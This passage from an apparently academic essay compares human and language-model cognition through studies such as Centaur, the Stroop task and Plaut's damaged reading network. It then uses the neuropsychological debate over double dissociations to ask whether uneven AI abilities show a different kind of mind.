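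We also don't know whether people and models make this error for the same reason. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out that people may have sound logical abilities that their beliefs interfere with. A model's errors might come from similar interference, or the model might be unable to handle logical form separately from content.

Gilestro argues that we don't apply the charge of copying to ourselves. People learn most of what they know from others, and we don't treat their education as proof that they can't think. He accepts that the charge can be fair in a particular case, and one way to check is to test the AI with materials that no one has written about.

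### When thinking makes things worse

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, usually helps with mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where it hurts performance. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words, and generated many new problems for each.

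In one task, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether a new string follows them too. They can often tell without being able to say how, and they do worse when they try to put the rules into words. GPT-4o got 87.5% of these problems right when it answered immediately but only 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would get 50%. Most of the other models also did worse after reasoning, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Describing a face also makes people worse at recognizing it. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested on faces did worse after reasoning in words, though one model's drop was small enough to be chance.

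The closest match came from a task about learning exceptions. The model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list repeatedly and getting feedback on each guess. One feature of the vehicles predicted the right group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so the model could memorize the answers instead. People asked to explain the groups tend to look for a general rule and make mistakes on the exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it still got only about eight of the ten vehicles right after 15 passes, which is the proportion that fits the rule.

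GPT-4o can't have copied these wrong answers, because the lists were new. It may have learned from human writing to explain things by simple rules, but if so, the habit misled it much as it misleads people. When Liu and colleagues firmly told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer slowed them down, so the habit was not fixed.

On the other tasks, the models did not consistently follow the human pattern. People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction, but on one set of such problems reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9%. People who deliberate over dozens of facts about four apartments choose badly, probably because they can't keep all the facts in mind. The models' prompts contained every fact, and reasoning mostly helped. Reasoning had no reliable effect on the models' performance on a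 puzzle about tilting glasses of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words.

Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim models and people work in the same way. They suggest that the two share some limits and differ in others, such as memory. This fits the idea that AI is a mind like ours with different resources. It fits equally well with the idea that AI is a different kind of system that also uses language, since people and models match in the cases where Liu and colleagues trace the human problem to the limits of language and of the generalizations it encourages.

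### Learning a rule from examples

Loo and colleagues compared how people and models learn, using an existing experiment in which people worked out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from examples. The participants saw a few coloured shapes at a time, guessed which ones were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. The word might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the same colour as another object in the set". The experiment had 112 such rules, and Loo and colleagues gave the tasks to the models as text.

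By the last quarter of each test, GPT-4 was labelling 98.7% of objects correctly for rules that only combine features, compared with 93.2% for people. For rules about how objects relate to each other, it got 73.7% right, compared with 79.2% for people. GPT-4 did badly no more often than a person did. It fell into the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, and when Loo and colleagues picked one person at random for each rule, those people scored that low on about 18%.

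To see whether a model could also match the course of human learning, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on the participants' answers. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, more than the best earlier model of human performance on this task, which has logical concepts built in. Gemma's accuracy also tended to dip where people's did, typically when a new example refuted the best guess so far. A second version, fine-tuned on the correct answers instead, got more objects right but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation.

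The difference between the two versions can support either side. Not every successful learner produces the human pattern, so matching it is some evidence of similar cognition. But the close match appeared only after training on human answers. That training improved Gemma's match on 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of it, so Gemma had not simply memorized answers. It hardly helped with two further rules that involved a new idea, whether a shape has the majority or minority colour. Gemma seems to have learned how people combine certain familiar ideas rather than a general human way of learning.

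GPT-4's own statements of the rules are harder to interpret. For "same colour as another object", it ended up listing large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that are not green. None of its final statements for the 78 rules about relations matched the true rule. This looks unlike human thinking, but Loo and colleagues have no record of the rules people had in mind, and they suggest that people may sometimes string features together in the same way. If they're right, AI may be more like us than it seems because we are less logical than we suppose. This defence has limits, though, because people became highly accurate on "same colour as another object", while the fine-tuned Gemma stayed close to guessing.

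### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues took training on human behaviour much further with Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. They present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition, partly because it can predict people's choices in situations it was not trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticizes the project.

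One of their main tests is the two-step task. A player chooses between two rockets, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other. The player then chooses between two aliens on that planet, whose chances of giving treasure gradually change. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when Binz's team replaced the rockets with magic carpets. They also report that fine-tuning made the model's internal states better predictors of the players' brain activity.

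Critics reply that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step toward a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it, because it proposes no mechanisms. The same method could in principle fit any behavioural data, including data that did not come from humans. Da Pelo and colleagues describe an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of assuming that whatever explains a person's behaviour also explains matching behaviour in a machine. Centaur's match with human choices is unsurprising because Binz's team trained it to match them.

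In the first part of their two-part framework, LAPITHS, Da Pelo and colleagues check whether a system has the mechanisms that psychologists think people use for a task. For the two-step task, they look for learning from each reward, a calculation of where each rocket is likely to lead, and a memory that holds information between choice and reward but is limited to three or four items. They judge that Centaur only meets the requirement to hold information between choice and reward, which carries a sixth of the weight.

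They then tested whether other models could predict human choices equally well. They gave five ordinary language models a description of how the rewards might work, with no fine-tuning, and measured how much probability each model assigned to what a person did:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

Here *aₜ* is the person's choice at step *t*, *xₜ* is the model's full prompt at that step, and *T* is the number of choices. A lower *L* means better prediction. The five models came close to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues also report high similarity to human brain activity, using a procedure that does not use a model's internal states.

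This is good evidence that Centaur's success doesn't depend on anything specially human that it gained from fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the view that AI shares our kind of cognition, because the five rivals are also language models, and someone who holds that view would expect them to do well. The comparison is also approximate, since Binz's team could read Centaur's probabilities directly, while Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate their models' probabilities by asking for the same choice 150 times. They also set a strict standard for mechanisms. A memory better than ours counts against a system, as do weights that stay fixed during the game, even if the system adapts its choices to the rewards listed in its prompt.

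### A likeness that breaks down under load

AI models can resemble people under some conditions but not others. In the Stroop task, people see colour names printed in a different colour of ink, such as "red" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that it interferes, and people take longer to answer when word and ink differ. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave AI models the task as pictures of word lists. According to their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models resembled people on short lists, doing slightly worse when word and ink did not match.

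The resemblance ended on longer lists. EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well until lists reached twenty words, but got only 24% right at forty. People stay accurate even on long lists. The models failed when they had to keep ignoring what the words meant. Length alone doesn't explain the failure, because they could still read the words almost perfectly and name the colours of rows of the letter X.

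These are older models, but TechRadar notes that the researchers also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample in September 2025 and found only slight improvements. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that models that write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. He considers this a way of avoiding the test, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. He also said that more training would probably let models handle longer lists.

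Patel and colleagues think the models lack executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and suppress automatic responses. Clinicians use the Stroop task to measure this ability in patients. A defender of the shared-kind view can therefore accept the result and count executive control, like long-term memory, among the faculties the models lack.

### What each side has to show

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that those who deny that language models have any cognition must say exactly which capacity the models lack. Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" isn't enough. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". A simple objective can evidently produce a complicated mind. Saying "it's just a machine" rules out machine cognition by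 definition. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Hussain and colleagues want critics to judge human and machine errors by the same standard, and they add that we may not notice how elementary our own errors are.

These demands apply to people who deny that AI thinks at all, not to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who regard AI as intelligent and strange. Hussain and colleagues say they take no position on whether AI's cognition is humanlike, and they accept that research on particular deficits can help establish how far a model's cognition extends.

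Gilestro adds that sceptics should say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and choose a test that would also count for a human or an animal. The same rule poses a problem for the shared-kind view. If its supporters treat every success as a sign of a mind like ours and every failure as a missing faculty, no result could count against it.

The view does lead to a prediction if its defenders mean "missing faculties" literally. Patel told Dolan that his group has begun to explore how to build executive control into AI models. If the models otherwise work as we do, adding it should produce the whole human pattern on the Stroop task, with high accuracy on long lists and a small, persistent drop in performance when the word and ink colour differ. A model that named forty colours perfectly but showed no such drop would have passed the test without becoming more like us.

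## The case that dissociations do not reveal how a mind is built

Both sides in this debate infer how a system is built from what it can do. Patel and colleagues, for example, saw AI models fail the Stroop task and concluded that the models lack executive control. Since the 1980s, several psychologists and philosophers have argued that such inferences are unreliable even for people with brain injuries, because different designs can produce the same pattern of lost and spared abilities.

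### One resource, several tasks

Tim Shallice, who helped to describe K.F., also worked out how dissociations can mislead. Davies quotes his example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so an injury to the reading system affects them first, and nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for them. Shallice called this a resource artefact, meaning a dissociation that arises because two tasks draw differently on one shared resource.

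Suppose that reading common words, reading rare words and naming pictures all depend on a single resource, and that a healthy person has 100 units of it. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of items a person gets right.

| Units left (invented) | Common words | Rare words | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 95 | 50 | 90 |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

A patient with 60 units left reads 95% of common words but 50% of rare ones, which is a single dissociation. With these figures, no patient could show the reverse, because common words are never harder than rare ones.

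The curves for rare words and pictures, however, cross. The patient with 60 units names 90% of pictures and reads 50% of rare words. A patient with 30 units names only 5% of pictures but reads 20% of rare words. The two patients show opposite patterns even though they differ only in how much of one resource they have lost.

The patient with 30 units is worse at both tasks, which is a sign that a single resource could explain the results. Shallice therefore proposed a stricter test, in which each patient must do better than the other on one of the tasks. If losing some of a resource never improves a score, whoever has more of it will do at least as well on every task, so a single resource can't produce this cross-over. H.M. and K.F. pass the test, since each did better than the other on one kind of memory.

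But the test also assumes that the same curves hold for everyone. Suppose two people both have 60 units of the resource left, but one has spent years naming pictures and the other has spent years reading rare words. The first might score 90% on pictures and 50% on rare words, and the second might score the reverse, even though their damage is identical. The universality assumption only partly rules this out, because it allows people to differ in how efficiently their components work.

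We have no reason to expect a language model trained on text to need the same amount of any resource for each task as a person does. A person and a model could therefore show a perfect crossover dissociation even if both relied on one general capacity.

### Shared parts, unequally used

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) asks us to imagine two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin too much and the other from putting the shot too much. Each can still do the other's event, because the javelin and the shot press on different parts of the hand. Both events use practically the whole motor system, including the same hand. But if we could see only the javelins and shots flying through the air, we might wrongly infer that people have a separate motor system for each event.

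This double dissociation passes Shallice's test. Both tasks use the same two resources, but each task depends more heavily on a different one.

Even when a double dissociation reveals separate components, they may be tiny. Some people are allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and others to peanuts but not prawns. People have one digestive system, in which a few chemical processes differ between the two foods, but someone who knew no anatomy might infer from the allergies that there are two systems.

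Chater's last example concerns back-up strategies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks use the same parts, so the dissociation comes entirely from what each person can do instead.

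In some systems it makes little sense to look for separate parts. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the opposite problem, yet the cells that handle the two locations belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

### Plaut's damaged reading network

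These examples show that the inference can fail, but not that it fails for anything like a mind. A simulated neural network is a better test because its designers know what parts it has. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree".

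Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives the reading scores of two patients the network was meant to help explain. P.W. could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract words, while C.A.V. could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. The obvious explanation is that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

The network had 32 units, or simulated neurons, for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Activity passed from the letter units through ten intermediate units to the meaning units, and from there to the speech-sound units. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units. The path from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and the clean-up loop gradually corrected it. The network trained on 40 words until it got the meaning and pronunciation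 of each one right.

Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words such as "rope" more features of meaning than abstract words such as "role". During training, the clean-up loop became better at restoring the meanings of concrete words because they had more features. Abstract words depended more on the first, rough version of their meaning being accurate.

Plaut then compared two kinds of damage. Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words but left its reading of concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more. The two damaged networks had opposite deficits, like the patients P.W. and C.A.V., even though all the connections were used to process both kinds of word.

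Someone who saw only the reading scores would have wrongly inferred that the network had one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. In fact, one part of the network made a rough estimate and another corrected it, which nobody could have guessed from the scores.

Lesions of the same size also had different effects, depending on which connections they happened to destroy. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. Plaut took this as a warning about single-patient studies, since a striking case may reflect the chance details of an injury.

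Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network, with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions of it, made ten copies of each and damaged the copies at random, giving 100 simulated patients. Removing connections between letters and meanings made most of these patients worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words, so damage to a single set of connections produced both halves of a double dissociation.

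That result is weaker than it sounds. Malharin and colleagues measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning and counted any imbalance between the two kinds of word as a deficit. None of the simulated patients differed greatly from the others, so it is unclear whether any had a gap as wide as P.W.'s.

### Larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a very small network on strings of eight 0s and 1s. It had to copy most strings unchanged. For the 32 of the 256 possible strings that began with 0000 or 1111, it had to copy the first five digits but switch each of the last three between 0 and 1. The task had a rule and a class of exceptions, much as English has regular and irregular verbs.

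Cutting one connection made the network fail on 50% of the exceptions and only 0.4% of the other strings. Cutting a different one made it fail on 41.5% of the strings that followed the rule and none of the exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater had not built separate parts into the network for the rule and the exceptions.

They doubted, however, that this would happen in a brain. The network had only 16 intermediate units, and in such a small system one unit or connection can have an enormous influence. Bullinaria later gave a way to measure this. Each output unit adds up contributions from the units before it. The contribution of unit *j* to output *i* is *cᵢⱼ* = *wᵢⱼaⱼ*, where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection and *aⱼ* is the activity of unit *j*. Its share of the total is

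*C* = *cᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *cᵢₖ*

If *C* is close to zero, cutting the connection has little effect. If *C* is above 1, the connection contributes more than the total because other contributions partly cancel it, and cutting it can reverse the answer. On one task, a network with 30 intermediate units had many connections with *C* above 1, while a network with 100 had very few.

When Bullinaria and Chater moved to larger networks, which spread each task over many units, the double dissociations became single ones, and damage always impaired exceptions before regular items. A change in the weights that helps with one regular item usually helps with the others, so the network learns regular items more securely and loses them only after more damage. Bullinaria warns that avoiding the artifacts of small networks can take tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires.

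If chance damage to a large, uniform network produces only single dissociations, a double dissociation is evidence of some division of labour, which partly supports the traditional inference.

Bullinaria denies that Plaut's network is the counterexample it appears to be. Plaut damaged two places that contributed differently to concrete and abstract words, and damage to each had the effect that Bullinaria's account would predict. Bullinaria thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call those places modules, and he suggests that everyone stop using the word. His reply successfully defends his own findings, but it doesn't refute Plaut's main point that neither place was a system for concrete words or for abstract ones.

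Bullinaria also found a case that broke his own rule. He trained a network on irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, so that practice roughly made up for their irregularity. He then obtained a full cross-over in a network with no separate parts by choosing the right amounts of two types of damage. This took careful balancing, but some of that balance may already exist in natural languages. Irregular words tend to be common, because rare ones drop out of the language or become regular.

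### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They proposed that researchers look instead for a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it exactly. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the scores on two tasks, there must be cases *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that

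*t*₁(*a*) > *t*₁(*b*) and *t*₂(*a*) > *t*₂(*b*)

*t*₁(*c*) > *t*₁(*d*) and *t*₂(*c*) < *t*₂(*d*)

The scores rise together between one pair of cases and move in opposite directions between another. The pairs can share a case, so three cases are enough.

Suppose that only one process varies, and call its efficiency *p*. Then *t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*). Assume that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are monotonic, meaning that neither score changes direction as *p* increases. Normally both scores rise, because more of a resource means better performance, and so they always move together. If one rose and the other fell, they would always move in opposite directions. One varying process can't produce both patterns, so a reversed association means that more than one process varies. A researcher who already knows that both scores rise with *p* needs only the second line, Shallice's cross-over, in which the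 scores move in opposite directions.

Suppose a newer AI model is better than an older one at both mathematics and counting mugs, while a person is worse than the newer model at mathematics but better at counting mugs. These three cases form a reversed association. If each task depends on its underlying processes in the same way in people and models, people and models can't differ in just one quantity. This would support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rejection of a single scale of intelligence.

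It would not show that mathematics and counting use separate modules. Two processes may vary while both contribute to both tasks, as the two patches of skin do in Chater's athletes. Dunn and Kirsner thought that the processes must at least be independent of each other, but Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample. Let the first score be *t*₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₂, and let the second process weaken as the first grows stronger, so that *p*₂ = −*p*₁². Then

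*t*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₁²

which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the second score is just *p*₁, both scores rise as *p*₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.4, but between 0.4 and 0.9 the first falls while the second keeps rising. That is a reversed association, although everything depends on *p*₁.

### What a complete set of patients could establish

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour asks how much researchers could learn if they eventually saw every possible patient. He represents the mind as a diagram of boxes and arrows between inputs and responses. He assumes universality and subtractivity, and also that an injury completely removes a box or arrow and that an ability disappears if any path it needs is broken. A method succeeds if it eventually settles on the right diagram and keeps it. The researchers may never know that they have succeeded,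 because the next patient could always show a new combination of deficits.

Researchers can discover a good deal under these assumptions. As a concrete version of Glymour's abstract example, take four abilities: repeating a heard word, writing down a heard word, reading a word aloud and copying a written word. In one possible diagram, all four go through a single central box. Deleting the box would remove all four abilities, and deleting an arrow into or out of it would remove two. A patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud therefore rules this diagram out. Some differences would stay hidden no matter how many patients researchers studied, such as whether one box or a chain of boxes does a job. Glymour adds that double dissociations have no special importance, because the inference depends on the full list of combinations of lost and spared abilities that occur.

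A patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud no longer rules the diagram out if an injury can weaken a box without destroying it, as Shallice assumed. Reading aloud might demand more of the central box than the other three abilities do, in which case mild damage to the box would abolish only reading aloud. Under these assumptions, Glymour calls the attempt to identify structure from deficits "hopeless" unless researchers already know which abilities demand the most of each part.

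He advises studying those demands directly and does not conclude that the field is futile. In AI, the amount of text that o1 produced on different versions of a task is a rough measure of such demands, though it can't show which part of the model does the extra work.

### The best explanation, not the only one

Davies accepts that many designs can produce a double dissociation, but he denies that this undermines neuropsychology. He thinks the critics are attacking a rule that practitioners never relied on, namely that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules. He notes that nobody writes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much", since everyone knows that reaction times can support a theory without proving it. He likewise replies to Glymour that data from patients need only count in favor of one theory over another, not lead infallibly to the right one.

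He uses Bayes' theorem to describe that shift. Let *T*₂ be a theory with two routes, *T*₁ a theory with one, and *DD* the double dissociation:

*P*(*T*₂ | *DD*) / *P*(*T*₁ | *DD*) = [*P*(*DD* | *T*₂) / *P*(*DD* | *T*₁)] × [*P*(*T*₂) / *P*(*T*₁)]

The last ratio compares the theories' probabilities before anyone saw the double dissociation. The ratio before it measures how much more strongly the two-route theory predicts the finding. Rival explanations such as Plaut's raise *P*(*DD* | *T*₁), which weakens the evidence for the two-route theory but cancels it only if the two theories predict the finding equally well.

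Davies takes an example from Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept regular past tenses and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The probability that two copies chosen at random would form a double dissociation is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Davies suggests running the same test on a two-route network. If the probability were higher there, a double dissociation would be evidence for two routes over one.

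That calculation is fair only if the patients are chosen at random, but neuropsychologists look for unusual patients. Anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would have found the one that completed the pair. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes the dissociations in a network of this type as the expected tails of a bell curve. Counting how often each pattern occurs helps guard against this problem, because a single-route network produces one pattern far less often than the other. Bormann and colleagues' tally of 29 patients like K.F. is better evidence than K.F. alone because that many cases are less likely to be a fluke.

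Davies argues that a dissociation usually leaves researchers with several possible explanations, and that they have to choose between them on other grounds. His main example is reading aloud. Bullinaria describes a patient, K.T., who could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones. Another patient, W.B., could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One theory is that people have one route that looks up whole words and another that applies pronunciation rules, and that each patient lost a different route.

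The rival theory, from Plaut and others, also has two routes, one of which goes through the meanings of words. But its direct route from spelling to sound can also learn irregular words, so no part of the system is essential only for them. Critics point to patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words correctly. Defenders reply that these patients relied less on meaning before their injuries, an answer that the psychologist Max Coltheart considers unfalsifiable. Both theories can explain K.T.'s and W.B.'s scores, so those scores can't settle the dispute.

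Chater thinks brain imaging has the same weakness as dissociations. Two tasks may activate different parts of the brain because they use a few different components, or because they use the same components to different degrees. Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that imaging supports inferences about the structure of the mind less well than dissociations do. One reason to agree is that an injury can show that a task needs some part of the brain, whereas a scan shows only which parts are active during the task. But dissociations could be better evidence than brain scans and still fail to distinguish Plaut's network from one with separate modules.

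### What follows for any network

Bullinaria and Chater conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether a given network could produce a particular double dissociation, so researchers have to build the network, damage it and observe the result. On this view, double dissociations are one kind of evidence among many, alongside the types of error a system makes and the order in which it learns things.

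This applies at least as strongly to AI. A language model might fail the Stroop task because it lacks a component for executive control, or because the task makes unusually heavy demands on something the model uses for every task. Back-up strategies also make results harder to interpret, since a model that can run code may do well only on the tasks that a short program can solve.

Uneven performance can still rule theories out. Chater points out that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it, and gives W.B.'s type of reading disorder as an example. McCoy and colleagues' cipher results can be used in the same way. GPT-4's failures on some shifts count against the idea that it had learned a general method for shifting letters, and that conclusion requires no assumption about which modules GPT-4 has.

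## Does a different profile make a different kind?

Ruling out one account of how GPT-4 handles ciphers is a long way from showing that it has a different kind of mind. Arguments from uneven abilities often run two conclusions together:

(a) Abilities X and Y are separable, because some system has one without the other.

(b) The system that has one without the other belongs to a different cognitive kind.

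The researchers who studied H.M. and K.F. argued for (a), about short-term and long-term memory. Nobody concluded (b) about either man, although each had a combination of abilities that healthy people don't have. So (b) needs extra premises. With research mathematics as X and counting coffee mugs as Y, the argument might go like this:

1. In people, X and Y go together.
2. The AI system has X without Y.
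3. So a different mechanism produces X in the AI system.
4. If a different mechanism produces X in a system, that system belongs to a different cognitive kind.
5. So the AI system belongs to a different cognitive kind.

### Do people have both abilities, and does the AI lack one?

Almost anyone who can do research mathematics can count mugs. This might be because counting is part of how people do mathematics, or because children learn to count long before anyone teaches them mathematics. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) lists influences of both sorts. Brain development and executive control help keep abilities together within a person, while schooling and shared culture affect which abilities occur together across a population. If schooling explains the link, then an AI system with only one of the two abilities has had an unusual education, which is weak evidence that it does mathematics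 in an unusual way.

It is also hard to establish whether the AI system really lacks Y. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. The paper describes an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

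One can also doubt that a model has X. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that a model may pass a test because its training data contained similar questions, and then fail a trivial variation. In that case it has neither X nor Y, and there is no dissociation to explain. But memorization can't account for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to memorize.

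### From a missing ability to a different mechanism

Even if the first two premises are true, the third doesn't follow from them. H.M. could repeat digits but couldn't form lasting memories, and nobody thinks he repeated digits by a different mechanism from other people. His case shows only that the mechanism can work without the ability he lost. An AI system might likewise do one task the way we do and be unable to do another because its developers never gave it the means.

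Some patients can recognize objects but not faces, and others can recognize faces but not objects. In *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, the philosopher Vincent Bergeron says this suggests that the systems for recognizing objects and faces each have at least one part the other lacks. It would be unreasonable to infer that the two systems have nothing in common, since both evidently rely on the same early stages of vision. A dissociation between humans and AI is just as compatible with shared parts.

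The inference is much stronger when a single method would produce both abilities. For example, GPT-4 succeeds more with some cipher shifts than others, even though one method works for all of them. Mathematics and mug counting are so different that having one ability without the other is little evidence of how a system does either.

Researchers can also look for the mechanism directly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. In people, each of these four domains relies on a largely separate brain network. For every task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

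contribution = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and *g* is how strongly a small change in that activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds differently to the two problems and affects the answer.

Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they disrupted the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The models had developed a division of labour like the brain's without anyone designing it.

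This counts against the idea that AI must be organized in an alien way, but a model could divide up tasks as the brain does and still carry them out differently. Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter for which tasks, which leaves open whether the neurons do arithmetic as people do. They also kept only problems that the models answered correctly, so their results provide little evidence about the abilities that models lack. And they assigned many tasks to brain networks on theoretical grounds, because nobody had scanned people doing those particular tasks.

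*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes how the brain keeps reading and writing partly separate while language models merge them into one code, and asks whether this difference puts the models at "a distinct point in the space of possible minds". This kind of argument is based on how a system works, so it could succeed even if a model's test scores exactly matched a person's.

### When a different mechanism matters

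Many philosophers would reject the fourth premise as it stands because they accept multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental states. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare the mind to chess, which people can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece counts as a pawn because of how it may move, whatever it is made of. If minds are like this, the fact that a language model runs on silicon is no reason to put it in a different cognitive kind.

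A believer in (b) can reply that "mechanism" means the method of processing information, not the material. But Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it, a bias they describe as the assumption that "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". A network that has learned a general way to add numbers is competent at addition, even if people add differently.

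Millière and Rathkopf are defending the network's competence, but a system can be fully competent and still belong to a different kind. For (b), we need to know which predictions carry over from people to the system. Suppose a person adds column by column and a network uses some other general method. Because both methods are general, we can expect both to get new sums right. But a person who forgets to carry a 1 will get an answer that is too low by 10, 100 or some other power of ten, and we have no reason to expect the same error from the network. We can therefore group the two together when predicting whether they can add, but not when predicting their mistakes. The fourth premise is therefore plausible only for differences in mechanism that affect what we can learn about one system by studying the other.

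### When one of the patients is a machine

Conclusion (a) has its own difficulties when one of the "patients" is an AI system, because the argument from H.M. and K.F. relied on the universality and subtractivity assumptions. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, report that Alfonso Caramazza, who helped to formulate these assumptions, concluded that if the surviving parts reorganized after an injury, we could learn nothing about normal cognition from the patient's performance.

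An AI system never had the human architecture, so it hasn't lost any part of it. A pocket calculator can add but can't speak, which proves that addition is possible without language, but not that people add without using the language parts of their brains. Similarly, a language model can show that one ability is possible without another, but not that the two have separate components in humans.

Developmental disorders are an intermediate case because they affect a mind while it is still forming. Children with specific language impairment tend to have trouble with regular past tenses, such as "walked". Some research suggests that children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have more trouble with irregular ones, such as "went". The psychologist Steven Pinker called this a "genetic double dissociation" and took it as evidence that the mind has separate systems for rules and memorized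 words.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, object that this assumes "Residual Normality", the idea that the rest of the mind develops normally around the impaired part. In their simulations, damaging a network before training could have very different effects from damaging it afterward, because the rest of the network adapted as it learned. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, add that different developmental anomalies can produce opposite deficits in a single integrated system. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that developmental disorders do provide evidence about the components of the mind. If the inference is disputed even for children, who share a species and much of their upbringing,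 it is much less secure for a machine.

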